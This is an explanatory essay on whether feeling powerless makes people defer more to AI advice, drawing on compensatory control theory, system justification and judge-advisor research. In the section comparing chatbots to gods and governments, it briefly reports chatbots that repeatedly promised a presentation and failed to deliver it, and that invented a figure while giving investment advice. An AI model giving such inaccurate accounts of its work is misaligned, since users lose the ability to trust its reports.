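# Does feeling powerless make people defer more to AI systems?

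## What counts as powerlessness, deference and over-reliance

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, or following it further than its quality warrants. Researchers looking for causes have mostly studied the systems, which tend to sound confident, and the users, who may lack time or expertise. Feeling powerless could be another cause. According to compensatory control theory in social psychology, people who lack control over their lives restore a sense of order in other ways, such as by believing in a strong government or a God who intervenes. Relying on a chatbot that answers almost any question might also restore that sense of order.

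A woman has lost her job and then her flat. She is staying with her sister and cannot afford a lawyer. She describes her situation to a chatbot and asks what to do. It recommends putting her remaining savings into the deposit on a new flat instead of waiting for emergency housing, and she pays the deposit the next morning. Did feeling powerless make her follow the advice more readily, and if so, was that a mistake?

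Her behavior is not enough to answer either question. She may have acted as she did because she felt that her own decisions never made a difference, because she knows little about housing, because the chatbot was the only free adviser available at eleven at night, or because the advice was good. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since a person convinced that her actions change nothing has less reason to act on anyone's advice.

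Two real housing disputes from November 2026 had very different outcomes. Tech Times UK's *60-Year-Old Man Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Cost Him His Home* (2026) describes a Danish man's lawsuit against OpenAI. He alleges that he withheld rent on ChatGPT's assurances and that this contributed to his eviction. Thorsen (2026) notes in *Danish man is suing OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his eviction* that the claims are unproven. Even if they were proven, they would not show that losing a home makes people defer, because he lost his after taking the advice. In London, a tenant looked up comparable rents and had an AI model draft his case against a rise of £17.92 a month. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* that the tribunal rejected the rise and cut his rent by about $279 a month.

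### Control, power, confidence and options

Perceived control is a person's belief that their own actions determine what happens to them. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, sorted more than 100 terms from this literature. One basic distinction is between objective control, which a person actually has, and subjective control, which they believe they have. Subjective control consists of believing both that some means of changing the outcome exists and that one can use it. The woman with the chatbot may be sure that the city houses people in her position but that it will never house her.

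A sense of power is the feeling that one can influence other people. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, distinguishes this feeling from power itself, which is control over resources that others want. How powerful people feel often doesn't match their position. Tost points to research on people who hold power but feel powerless, and to evidence that some people are disposed to feel powerful whatever their position. A sense of power can also differ from perceived control. A manager may influence a whole department and still believe that luck will decide whether it survives the year. But the two usually rise and fall together, and an experiment that lowers one may well lower the other, which makes it hard to tell which one changed people's behaviour. "Powerlessness" is the everyday word for a lack of either or both, so it matters which one the researchers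 measured in each study.

Self-confidence in a particular task is narrower than either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from 160 photographs how likely it was that the person shown was over 21, with recommendations from an AI. Ten points more confidence in their own judgment, on a 100-point scale, was associated with about 0.03 less estimated weight on the AI's recommendations, where a weight of 1 would mean ignoring their own view. Ten points more belief in the AI's accuracy was associated with about 0.03 more weight. People can doubt their ability at a task without feeling powerless in life. A study that finds more deference among people with low perceived control, but doesn't measure their confidence in the task, may therefore have found only the link between low task confidence and deference.

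Feeling powerless can also reflect an actual lack of options. People from lower social classes report having less control over their lives, and research reviewed in *Effect of social class on personal control beliefs* (2023) suggests that this perception is at least partly accurate. If poorer people turn out to follow chatbots more closely, the reason might be that they feel powerless, or that they can't afford alternatives such as a solicitor. These explanations are hard to separate with surveys. Experiments work better because researchers can change how much control a randomly chosen half of the participants feel they have, without changing anyone's finances.

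How long the feeling lasts also matters. In *Biased by success and failure*, Preuss and Hennecke (2018) used a long-running German household survey to track people's locus of control, the belief that their own actions rather than outside forces shape their lives, which is closely related to perceived control. Losing a job through a plant closure had no long-lasting effect on it, but it fell by 30 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) during unemployment. *Unemployment and reemployment effects on locus of control and health* analyzed 7,908 people from the same survey and found the drop only after involuntary job loss. A new job reversed it. So the woman in the example probably feels a temporary loss of control that work would reverse, while someone else may have felt that way since school. Laboratory experiments mostly create momentary feelings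 and surveys mostly capture lasting ones, and the two may not affect advice-taking in the same way.

Finally, people can feel powerless over life as a whole, over a single task such as making sense of an eviction notice, or over the AI system itself, if they cannot check its answer or overrule its decision. Compensatory control theory is about powerlessness over life as a whole. Lacking control over the AI system could well put people off using it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people choose among three AI advisors for a set of hypothetical tasks, with the option of choosing none. People chose none 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. Willingness to ask a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to willingness to let it decide.

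### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party because one expects it to do well. Reliance is acting on its advice. Either can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. This describes many people who cannot afford a professional. Questionnaires about trust therefore cannot replace observations of what people do.

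Deference means putting another party's judgment ahead of one's own. Suppose the woman read the chatbot's reasons for paying the deposit, compared them with what she knew and agreed. She relied on the advice but hardly deferred to it. If she thought the deposit was a bad idea but paid it because she assumed the chatbot knew better, she deferred. An observer who sees only the payment cannot tell whether she deferred.

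Over-reliance is reliance that goes wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as something a person does on a particular occasion, and distinguishes it from over-dependence, a longer pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgment and learning. The paper also points out that people can usually find out whether advice about medicine or programming was right, but life choices often have no agreed correct answer. Over-reliance on personal advice is therefore harder to detect, though it may matter more. The woman, for example, may never learn how the emergency housing would have turned out.

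Experiments get round this by using questions with known answers, usually in three steps. The participant makes a first judgment, sees the advice and then makes a final judgment. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this procedure, known as the judge-advisor system, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had people decide once before seeing the advice. With yes-or-no questions, the informative cases are those in which the person and the AI start out disagreeing:

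| First judgment | AI advice | Final judgment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person rightly took the advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person wrongly kept to their own view |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly kept to their own view |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person over-relied on the AI |

Researchers differ on how to score a fifth case, in which a person who was already wrong receives equally wrong advice and stays wrong. The older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts this as over-reliance. A newer one leaves it out, since the advice may have changed nothing. The choice of convention could decide the result of a study on powerlessness. If people who feel little control also do worse at the task, they will agree with wrong advice more often, and under the older convention they will look more deferential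 even if the AI never changed their answers.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moved. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the woman has to guess how many days an application for housing aid will take. She guesses 40. The chatbot's estimate is 60, and she changes hers to 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 days between her first guess and the chatbot's estimate, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the chatbot, and 1 would mean she adopted its estimate.

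If the true answer is 58 days, the advice reduced her error from 18 days to 3. If it is 42 days, the advice increased her error from 2 days to 13. The weight is 0.75 in both cases because it measures only how much she relied on the advice, not whether she should have.

The formula has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. Somebody who guesses 40, hears 41 and ends on 45 gets a weight of 5. To deal with this, one version of the analysis in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops rounds with a gap of less than five units and limits every ratio to the range from 0 to 1. An average weight also doesn't show how many people changed their answers. In the pension experiment reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), the mean weight on an AI's portfolio recommendation was 0.41, but 77 participants did not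 change their portfolios at all, and the mean among those who did was 0.51. A procedure that made people feel powerless could raise the overall mean by getting more people to change their answers, or by moving the same people further.

Is 0.41 too much, or too little? That depends on how good the advisor is compared with the person. If both are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the weight that gives the most accurate final answers is

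best weight = (person's error variance) / (person's error variance + advisor's error variance)

where the error variance is the average squared error. Two equally good judges should meet halfway, at 0.5. If the woman's typical error is twice the chatbot's, her variance is four times as large and the best weight is 4/5, or 0.8. Her 0.75 would then be slightly too low. The assumptions are generous, and real chatbots can be wrong in systematic ways, but the direction of the argument holds up well without them: the less a person knows relative to the advisor, the more weight the advice deserves.

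More deference is not in itself an error. Someone with few resources is often choosing between a chatbot and their own guess, and following the chatbot's advice closely is sensible when that advice is sound, as it can be. In one illustrative exchange in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a woman whose husband has just left asks how to pay next month's rent. The model suggests asking the landlord for a temporary reduction, applying for emergency rental assistance and contacting a tenants' rights organisation. None of these costs much to try. *HeyFriend Helper* (2026) describes a chatbot for low-income residents of Chicago that works from 20 prepared questions and answers, which the researchers refined with a community agency. The prepared answer to "What should I do?" includes a referral to 2-1-1, a round-the-clock line that connects people with local services.

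Powerlessness causes over-reliance only if it makes people follow wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected, or give advice more weight than the advisor's record justifies. If it makes people more likely to follow both good and bad advice, they may do better overall with an accurate advisor and worse with a poor one. Signal-detection measures can distinguish these possibilities because they separate a general readiness to accept advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad.

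### Effect sizes, correlations and Bayes factors

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In *It's All About Power*, a set of studies testing a German questionnaire on the sense of power, participants recalled either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them, then rated how powerful they felt at that moment from 1 to 7. Those who recalled having power averaged 5.04 and the others 4.67, with a standard deviation of about 1.09, so d = 0.37/1.09 = 0.34. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.34, the groups overlap so much that a random person who recalled having power would feel more powerful than a random person from the other group only about six times in ten.

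In the same set of studies, people's sense of power correlated with their self-esteem at r = .52, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Squaring r gives 0.27, which means each measure accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. The two overlap considerably, but most of the variation in each is not shared. The correlation doesn't show which one causes the other, or whether something else causes both.

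A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A value of 6 in favour of an effect means that the results are six times as probable if the effect exists as if it does not. A value of 1/6 means the reverse, and a value near 1 means that the data barely favour either hypothesis. Bayes factors are useful for failed replications because, unlike ordinary significance tests, they can be used to distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. The value depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed beforehand, and a reader who already thought the effect very unlikely may reasonably remain doubtful after a 6.

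## Why low control might raise or lower deference

Compensatory control theory treats control as secondary to order. People want to live in a world where events have causes and actions have predictable results, and feeling in control of their lives is one way to be confident that they do. When that feeling weakens, other sources of order can take its place, so the theory treats personal control and its substitutes as interchangeable (Noordewier and Rutjens, 2020, *Personal need for structure shapes the perceived impact of reduced personal control*). Anything that convinces the woman who lost her job and flat that events follow a pattern might therefore help her feel better, even if she doesn't regain control.

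### From lost control to restored order

Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Who needs control?*, divide the process into three stages. First, a drop in perceived control threatens the belief that the world is orderly. The person then does something to strengthen that belief. Once it is secure again, they feel able to influence events and return to pursuing their goals. An unpleasant feeling pushes people from the first stage to the second. Kay and colleagues (2009), in *Compensatory Control*, argue that compensating helps people cope with the anxiety of lacking control, and that a lack of control triggers the process but other threats and bad moods do not.

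The woman lost her flat despite doing nothing wrong, so decisions by landlords and housing offices might start to seem random, which would frighten her. She would then look for something that makes them seem less arbitrary. Once she found it, filling in application forms would feel worthwhile again.

In early experiments that Gibbs and colleagues review, people who had just recalled an event they could not control were more likely to deny that chance controlled their lives. According to the theory, the denial is a defense against the thought that chance does control them. In later studies, people who felt little control viewed ambiguous situations at work more negatively, such as getting several tasks from a supervisor without knowing which came first. A chatbot that put the tasks in order would remove that source of discomfort.

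Any of these links can fail. A prisoner, for example, has very little control but lives in an extremely orderly place. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that losing control is less threatening to people who see themselves mainly as members of a group and expect to adjust to others. That outlook is less common in Western countries, where most of the research comes from. People also differ in how much they mind disorder. Noordewier and Rutjens asked 161 participants at Leiden University to recall an event over which they had no control. Participants with a stronger need for structure (a preference for clear and predictable situations) rated their event as more important and more unpleasant, even though two independent coders who read the stories saw no such difference. If the theory explains reliance on AI, a control threat (an experimental procedure meant to lower perceived control) should increase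 reliance mostly among people with a high need for structure.

The last stage suggests that the extra deference might be temporary. In one experiment, ethnic minority participants in Canada who read that their society was becoming fairer were more motivated to pursue long-term goals than those who read something unrelated. By analogy, a chatbot that helped the woman understand the housing system might leave her readier to argue her own case and less in need of the chatbot. If her deference kept growing for months, either the chatbot would not be restoring her sense of order or her deference would have some other cause.

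### Four ways of restoring order

Landau, Kay and Whitson (2015), in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, distinguish four strategies:

- strengthening personal agency, by building up the belief that one can act effectively;
- believing in and siding with an external agent, meaning a person, institution, god or machine that seems to keep events under control;
- adopting a specific belief about what leads to what in the situation where control is low, such as "the housing office helps people who call before nine";
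- adopting general beliefs that the world is structured, by preferring simple, clear and consistent interpretations even of matters unrelated to the original problem.

Earlier research had documented all of these except the preference for structure in general. Surprisingly, this preference implies that people who lack control would welcome a clear interpretation even when it is bad news, such as a pessimistic forecast about their health.

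Only siding with an external agent leads directly to deference. Strengthening personal agency could have the opposite effect, since the woman might reject the chatbot's plan because she wants the decision to be hers. The theory therefore predicts that people who feel powerless will look for order, but not that they will defer to AI. Whether they find that order in an AI system depends on what they take the system to be and what other sources of order are available.

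If the sources of order are interchangeable, a person who already has one should need another less. For this reason, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* that the Dutch welfare state may make God less important as a source of control in the Netherlands than in the United States. The same reasoning would apply to chatbots, and researchers could test it by lowering participants' perceived control, reminding half of them that their government is stable and competent, and then measuring how far everyone follows an AI's advice. The reminder should reduce deference if people were using the AI as a source of order, but should make little difference if they were deferring only because they had lost confidence in their own estimates.

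### What an AI system could be used for

A user who treats the AI as an external agent hands over the decision. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, call this using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, as a "decision-maker", in contrast to a "strategist", which gives the user options to choose from. One of their participants reported asking AI to make decisions when stressed or facing big choices, and wanting to work things out alone once life was back to normal. Compensatory control theory would predict that deference changes with circumstances in this way, though a tired person might behave the same way. Users may also be drawn to the arrangement itself. Friesen, in *Seeking Structure in Social Organization*, proposes that hierarchies attract people because they offer structure. A settled rule that the AI decides and the user follows would also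 offer structure, even to a user who doubted that the AI knew better.

People could also use AI systems to regain personal agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Participants most often reported a greater sense of being able to shape their own lives. Koh, a parent looking for autism support, had learned enough from a chatbot to question clinicians' expertise and defer to them less, and said, "I no longer feel that I'm out of control." People in unstable circumstances used chatbots for more parts of their lives and reported the largest gains. On this account, powerlessness should lead to heavy use of AI systems, but not necessarily to much deference to them.

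People may instead want explanations. The woman could ask why the landlord chose another tenant, or what the silence from the housing office means. She might accept the chatbot's answers and still ignore its advice about the deposit, so a study that recorded only her decisions would miss the effect. A neat but false explanation would restore a sense of order just as well for someone who cannot tell that it is false. Giving reasons may also add to the AI's authority. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that justifications from AI models can sway moral judgments by making the AI seem unbiased. Researchers could test whether low control makes people want neat explanations by offering participants a choice between an answer that names a single cause and a more accurate one that gives several possible causes. If it does, participants whose sense of control has been threatened should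 choose the single cause more often.

### Other explanations

**Low confidence.** People who feel powerless may doubt their own judgment and therefore give advice more weight, a possibility that researchers have examined mostly with human advisors. The formula for the best weight in the previous section shows how this differs from compensatory control, if the actual errors are replaced with the errors that a person believes they and the advisor make. Suppose the woman thinks her guesses about waiting times are typically as far off as the chatbot's. She should give its advice a weight of 0.5. After losing her flat, she comes to believe that her typical error is one and a half times the chatbot's:

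weight = 1.5² / (1.5² + 1²) = 2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 0.69

If her guesses are in fact as good as they were, she now gives the advice about 0.19 too much weight. But suppose that her opinion of herself stays the same, and her need for order makes the chatbot seem more accurate, so that she believes its typical error is only two-thirds of her own:

weight = 1² / (1² + (2/3)²) = 1 / 1.44 ≈ 0.69

Weight of advice is the same whether a participant lost faith in her own judgment or gained faith in the chatbot, so researchers cannot use it to tell which happened. They would have to ask participants separately how accurate they think they are and how accurate they think the chatbot is.

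**Dependence.** System justification is the tendency to see existing arrangements as fair and legitimate, even when they work against one's own interests. *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in a nationally representative sample of US employees, those who depended more on their job financially saw their supervisor as more legitimate. In the paper's experiments, making participants feel powerless increased their support for the social system and for government authorities. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, told Krakovsky (2015) that believing one is being treated unfairly is uncomfortable, and that people who feel unable to change their circumstances may only be able to ease that discomfort by rationalizing them.

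Applied to AI, this explanation depends on whether the user has another source of advice. The woman has a motive to think the chatbot is a good adviser if it is the only one she can afford, but not if her sister is a housing lawyer. The same should be true of a human adviser she couldn't replace. In *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Aaron Kay stresses that people who justify a system don't just put up with it but come to see it as how things should be. The woman would therefore rate bad advice as better than it is, and not just follow it with private doubts. She might also stop checking it. Shepherd and Kay's *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* found that people who felt uninformed about a complicated issue depended more on the government, trusted it more and then avoided learning about the issue.

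Kay and Friesen's *On Social Stability and Social Change* lists four conditions that lead people to justify a system: low personal control, a threat to the system, dependence on it and inability to escape it. An experiment that only threatens participants' sense of control therefore can't show whether they defer to justify the system or to find order. Varying whether they have another adviser to turn to would distinguish these explanations better.

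The evidence for system justification is disputed. Morinaga, Higashi and colleagues (2019), in *A sense of power and system justification*, found almost no correlation between sense of power and system justification among 91 Japanese students (r = .083, where the theory predicts a negative correlation). In an experiment with 53 students, recalling an experience of powerlessness made no significant difference to system justification, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect. *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory* instead explains support for unfavorable systems by people's identification with social groups. That explanation would be harder to extend to chatbots, which most users presumably don't regard as members of their group.

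When somebody threatens a freedom, people often become motivated to reassert it, which psychologists call reactance. A chatbot that told the woman she must pay the deposit today might put her off a plan she would otherwise have liked. Reactance would make people resist good advice as much as bad, and it should be strongest when an AI gives orders or acts without asking. But a broader loss of control can reverse this effect. Knight, Tobin and Hornsey, in *From fighting the system to embracing it*, found that losing control made people who are prone to reactance more inclined to justify the system, despite their usual dislike of authority. The woman might resent a chatbot's orders but, after a month of sleeping on her sister's sofa, still be glad that something seems to be in charge.

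**Learned helplessness.** People who repeatedly find that their actions make no difference may stop trying, even when trying would now work. They would ask fewer questions, check fewer answers and act on less advice. Whether this looks like deference depends on what happens when they do nothing. In the usual experiment, participants who do nothing keep their first estimate, so helplessness lowers the weight of advice. On a form that already contains the AI's answer, doing nothing means accepting it. An experiment with both layouts could detect helplessness, which should reduce reliance on the AI in the first layout and increase it in the second.

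These are the predictions for people who feel powerless, compared with people who don't:

| Explanation | AI or human advisor? | Good or bad advice? | If the AI caused the powerlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as external agent | Whichever seems more in control of events | More of both followed | Order sought elsewhere |
| AI as a tool | Whichever adds more to the person's own abilities | More of both requested, but not necessarily followed | Less use, unless the person can regain control of the AI |
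| AI as a source of explanations | Whichever gives the clearer account | Neat answers preferred, right or wrong | Clear accounts of the AI itself preferred |
| Low confidence | Whichever seems more accurate | More of both followed | More deference if the AI has outperformed the person |
| System justification | Whichever the person cannot do without | Bad advice excused | More deference if there is no way around the AI |
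| Reactance | Whichever gives orders | More of both rejected | Less deference |
| Learned helplessness | No difference | Neither checked | Fewer challenges to its decisions |

AI might make people feel powerless, and they might respond by relying on it more. One line of research suggests that they may turn to other people instead. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* describes three experiments on the threat from robots, the first with 270 Chinese participants. Yu, one of the researchers, concluded that such threats can nudge people toward more hierarchical and unequal social arrangements, but less so when society seems able to manage the robots. People apparently regained a sense of order through human hierarchies. However, reading about robots is quite different from depending on an AI system every day, and dependence could make people resigned. *Toward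 an Actionable Socioeconomic-Aware HCI* (2021) suggests that low perceived control, together with deference to authority, may make poorer computer users more accepting of bad outcomes such as error messages and submit buttons that don't work.

### How far a chatbot resembles a god or a government

People believe that gods and governments run things, whereas a chatbot mostly gives advice that the user then has to carry out. Compensatory control theory would explain deference to a chatbot only if users believed that it knows or influences how events will turn out, is consistent, and is on their side.

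The original 2008 research suggests that influence over events matters. As Hoogeveen and colleagues recount, a control threat increased belief in a God who controls events but not in a God presented as a creator. Their own much larger study failed to reproduce the effect on belief in a controlling God. If influence does matter, a chatbot that controls nothing should be as little help as a creator God.

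Astrologers may be a better comparison. Hoogeveen and colleagues also list experiments in which threatening people's sense of control affected their endorsement of horoscopes and belief in precognition, the supposed ability to foresee events. An astrologer claims to know what will happen without claiming to cause it, so apparent knowledge might be enough to appeal to people who feel powerless. Cheng and colleagues compare chatbots with the oracles of ancient Greece, whose ambiguous answers left people to work out the meaning. But chatbots give specific answers at any hour. Someone looking for order might find that more comforting, and it leaves them less to judge for themselves.

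AI systems that make decisions are more like a government. Suppose the housing office uses AI to rank applicants. The ranking would affect what happens to the woman, and she might come to defend it as fair, but she would be accepting a decision rather than following advice. An AI system's power over events can also put people off, as it did in the study by Park and colleagues.

People can believe an agent is in control without taking its advice. According to Gibbs and colleagues, the agent need not be benevolent, since people who felt little control were more likely to believe in conspiracies by powerful groups other than their own. Believing in a conspiracy makes events seem intended instead of random, but it gives people no reason to seek the conspirators' guidance. Similarly, losing control could convince someone that AI companies secretly run the economy and lead them to stop using chatbots.

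The need for consistency is another problem for the idea that people defer to AI for a sense of order. Landau, Khenfer and colleagues (2018), in *When and Why Does Belief In a Controlling God Strengthen Goal Commitment?*, found that belief in divine control helped people pursue their goals only when it implied a predictable world, not when God intervened in mysterious ways. A chatbot that recommends the deposit on Monday and emergency housing on Tuesday should therefore be a poor source of order. Yet many of the users whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed tolerated serious errors. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised a presentation for investors and failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it. "It isn't supposed to be reliable," said another user, whose chatbot had invented a figure while giving him investment advice. People who valued the AI for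 its order should have minded more. Their reactions make more sense if they valued it as a tool that made them feel capable. However, the researchers deliberately recruited daily users, who had presumably not been put off by earlier mistakes.

People may also defer to AI because it seems expert. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* (van Elk, 2022) describes evidence of an "Einstein effect", in which participants around the world rated a statement as more profound when it came from a scientist than from a guru. Users who feel in control of their lives could be just as impressed by a chatbot's apparent expertise, so only a difference in deference between people with low and high perceived control would support any of the explanations above. At least one finding suggests that this difference may not be simple. *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial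 intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which people with a greater sense of personal control had more positive experiences with AI. Enjoying AI is not the same as deferring to it, though, and people who feel in control may get more out of a chatbot because they find it easier to ignore.

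## The original studies of God and government

The claim that people who lack control turn to an external agent goes back largely to *God and the government*, by Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008). They tested it in four experiments and a survey covering 67 nations. None of these studies involved an adviser, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy. But they help show which external agents appeal to people who feel powerless, and when.

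### Belief in a controlling God

In the first experiment, one group of participants described a good event from the past few months over which they had total control, and the other group described one over which they had none. Some participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how feasible it was that God or "some type of nonhuman entity" was at least partly in control of events in the universe, and how far events follow such a being's plan. Others answered questions about God as a creator instead.

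The choice of a good event matters because writing about a bad one, such as an eviction, would make people feel sad as well as powerless, and they might turn to God for comfort because they were sad. An unexpected gift is also outside a person's control, but remembering it is pleasant.

Recalling an uncontrollable event strengthened participants' belief in a God who controls events, but not their belief in God as creator. It had no significant effect on how religious they said they were. Apparently it changed their view of how much God does, at least briefly.

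The contrast with the creator God is harder to interpret than it first seemed because, as Hoogeveen and colleagues point out, a God who created the universe may also make the world seem structured. If so, belief in the creator should have risen too.

Each group had only about nine people, and the effect disappeared in the much larger replication. The experiment also lacked a neutral group, so feeling powerless may have strengthened belief in a controlling God, or feeling in charge may have weakened it. An experiment on AI advice that compared the same two groups would have the same problem. If the powerless group followed a chatbot more closely, it might be because remembering a success had made the other group overconfident.

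The second experiment examined the cause of the effect. According to Patheos' *Out of control* (2009), a blog post that Tom Rees wrote from the original papers, participants who had thought about uncontrollable events became more convinced that the universe is not random, and this explained their stronger belief in God. The theory predicts this result. However, believing that God directs events implies believing that they aren't random, so the two answers would move together whichever belief changed first.

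In *On the belief in God*, Laurin, Kay and Moscovitch (2008) examined the role of anxiety. Their 47 participants imagined being alone at night with someone pursuing them. In one version of the story they saved themselves by phoning the police, and in the other the police happened to arrive. Both versions end safely, so the main difference is who caused the rescue. When the police happened to arrive, participants who felt more anxious afterward believed more strongly in a controlling God. Anxiety made no difference to this belief among participants who had imagined phoning the police themselves.

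The researchers assigned people to a story but not to a level of anxiety, so the anxious and calm participants may have differed in other ways. Rees noticed that the calm participants in the powerless group had strikingly little belief in God, and wondered whether the least religious people are the ones who stay calm during a scary story. But that wouldn't explain why the calm participants who phoned the police believed more. With 47 people, chance could also have produced the pattern. If Laurin and colleagues are right, though, people who calmly accept having no say should be less drawn to an AI system than people who are frightened by having no say, so a study of chatbot users should measure anxiety as well as perceived control.

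### Support for governments that people trust

For their third study, Kay and colleagues used the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Across 67 nations, people who felt they had less control over their lives were more likely to want the government to take more responsibility. Rees reports that this link disappeared in countries with corrupt governments.

Both results have a simpler explanation. Be'ery and Ben-Nun Bloom (2015), in *God and the Welfare State*, describe a similar survey finding by Pitlik and Kouba, who argue that people who think success doesn't depend on effort see market outcomes as less just and are keener for the state to insure them. This is a judgment about fairness and risk, and people can make it without needing order. They also wouldn't want insurance from a government that steals the premiums. The woman who lost her job and her flat has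 good reason to want the city to do more about housing, even if she thinks its officials are fools.

The fourth study is harder to explain in this way because it was an experiment. Lowering participants' perceived control made them defend the social and political system more. According to Rees, it also made them resist change, but only if they trusted the government.

The effect was absent where governments were corrupt and among people who distrusted theirs, so participants were evidently not drawn to just any powerful institution. But the results don't show whether people had to believe that the government meant well, or only that it could keep order. A corrupt government is often incompetent as well as self-serving, and people may distrust a government for either reason.

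The same question arises with AI, since users may think a chatbot is very capable and still doubt the motives of the company behind it. Researchers could separate the effects of perceived competence and goodwill by telling some participants that a housing chatbot is highly accurate and others that it often makes mistakes. They could then tell half of each group that a tenants' charity runs the chatbot and the other half that a landlords' association does. If the effect depends on goodwill, threatening participants' sense of control should increase reliance on the charity's chatbot more than on the landlords'.

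Supporting a government is also different from deferring to it. The 2008 studies measured what people believed about external agents and how warmly people felt toward them, but not whether people would replace their own judgment with an agent's.

The last experiment tested the process in reverse. Some participants watched a video that portrayed the government as incompetent at keeping order. Participants then pressed a key to try to make a green circle appear on a screen. Nobody controlled the circle, but those who had seen the video were more likely to say they had controlled it. By analogy, watching a chatbot fail might make people overconfident in their own judgment. They would then give its advice too little weight, and a researcher could easily mistake this for ordinary distrust of the chatbot.

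### God and government as substitutes

If external agents are interchangeable, losing faith in one should increase people's faith in another. Kellogg Insight's *Government or God?* (2010), from Northwestern University's business school, describes a set of studies in which Aaron Kay, Adam Galinsky and colleagues tested this. They questioned Malaysian university students two weeks before and two weeks after the country's 2008 general election. Students believed more strongly in a controlling God before the election, when the government seemed less stable. Something else that changed during those weeks could have been responsible, as Scientific American's *In God We Trust* points out. The end of the campaign is one possibility.

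In an experiment described in Pacific Standard's *The Psychological Seesaw of God and Country*, 48 Canadians read a made-up news article suggesting either that their government might soon fall or that it was secure. Those who read that it might fall believed more in a controlling God. The researchers ran a further experiment to test whether people might instead be turning to God for meaning, because an unstable government undermines their national identity. Reading about an unstable government increased belief in God as a controller but had no effect on belief in God as a source of meaning.

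Another experiment tested the reverse effect, of beliefs about God on support for government. Its 79 participants read one of two articles supposedly published in the journal *Science*. One described growing scientific belief in a God who keeps intervening to change the course of cosmic history. According to the other, God might exist but the laws of physics would prevent any interference in human affairs. Participants then answered eight questions about their support for the national government, and those who had read that God could not intervene supported it more.

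These manipulations made one external agent seem weaker and measured faith in another. None targeted participants' control over their own lives, so they concern only the claim that such agents are interchangeable. They also expose a weakness in the theory, which doesn't specify how people will restore order when they doubt an agent. Doubts about the government made people overestimate their own control in the 2008 experiment with the green circle, but strengthened belief in God in the 2010 experiments. A tenant whom the housing office has let down might trust herself more, pray, or ask a chatbot. To find out which, researchers would have to offer participants several options at once and see which they choose.

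Evidence about whole societies fits the idea of substitution fairly well, though the United States is a large exception. The Acton Institute (2018), a think tank, reports on a later study of nations and US states. Between 2008 and 2013, better government services in a given year predicted lower religiosity one to two years later. This order makes it less likely that declining religion caused the better services, but something else, such as rising living standards, could have contributed to both. The United States has remained religious as its institutions developed. Pacific Standard reports that Kay and his coauthors attribute this to immigration from countries with fragile institutions and to inequality, which they say has kept many Americans from feeling that their own lives have become more stable. This may well be right, but explaining a result after the fact supports a theory less than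 predicting it would.

Be'ery and Ben-Nun Bloom's experiments are harder to reconcile with the idea that God and the state are substitutes. If they are, reminding people that God is in control should reduce their support for the welfare state. But across three experiments with Israeli Jews, American Jews and American Catholics, the reminders mostly increased support for income redistribution, which suggests that God and the state can be complements. The first experiment had 113 Israeli participants, about two-thirds of them religious. Some answered questions about God's control before giving their views on welfare, some got the reminder in an essay, and a control group had no reminder.

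Redistribution is an unusual test case because supporting it means helping others as well as relying on the state. People who have just thought about a God who watches and judges them may feel more generous. The Canadian participants, by contrast, answered questions about the government's legitimacy. Both results could therefore be correct, but then greater faith in God or government does not always reduce reliance on the other. Similarly, having one trusted source of guidance may not make AI less appealing. Someone with a good doctor might rely less on a chatbot for medical advice, or might consult both and feel surer when they agree.

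### Low control and political change

Threatening people's sense of control can also turn them against established institutions. *Political change as group-based control* (Rodríguez-López, de Lemus and colleagues, 2022) starts from a rival theory, that people who lack personal control try to regain it through the groups they belong to. A nation that seems unable to act does little to restore their sense of control, so the theory predicts that they will reject the parties that keep it that way. The researchers ran four experiments in Spain and one in France between 2015 and 2017, when new parties were breaking up the old party systems after the 2008 economic crisis. In four of the five, participants in the low-control condition supported the main traditional conservative party less than those in the high-control condition did.

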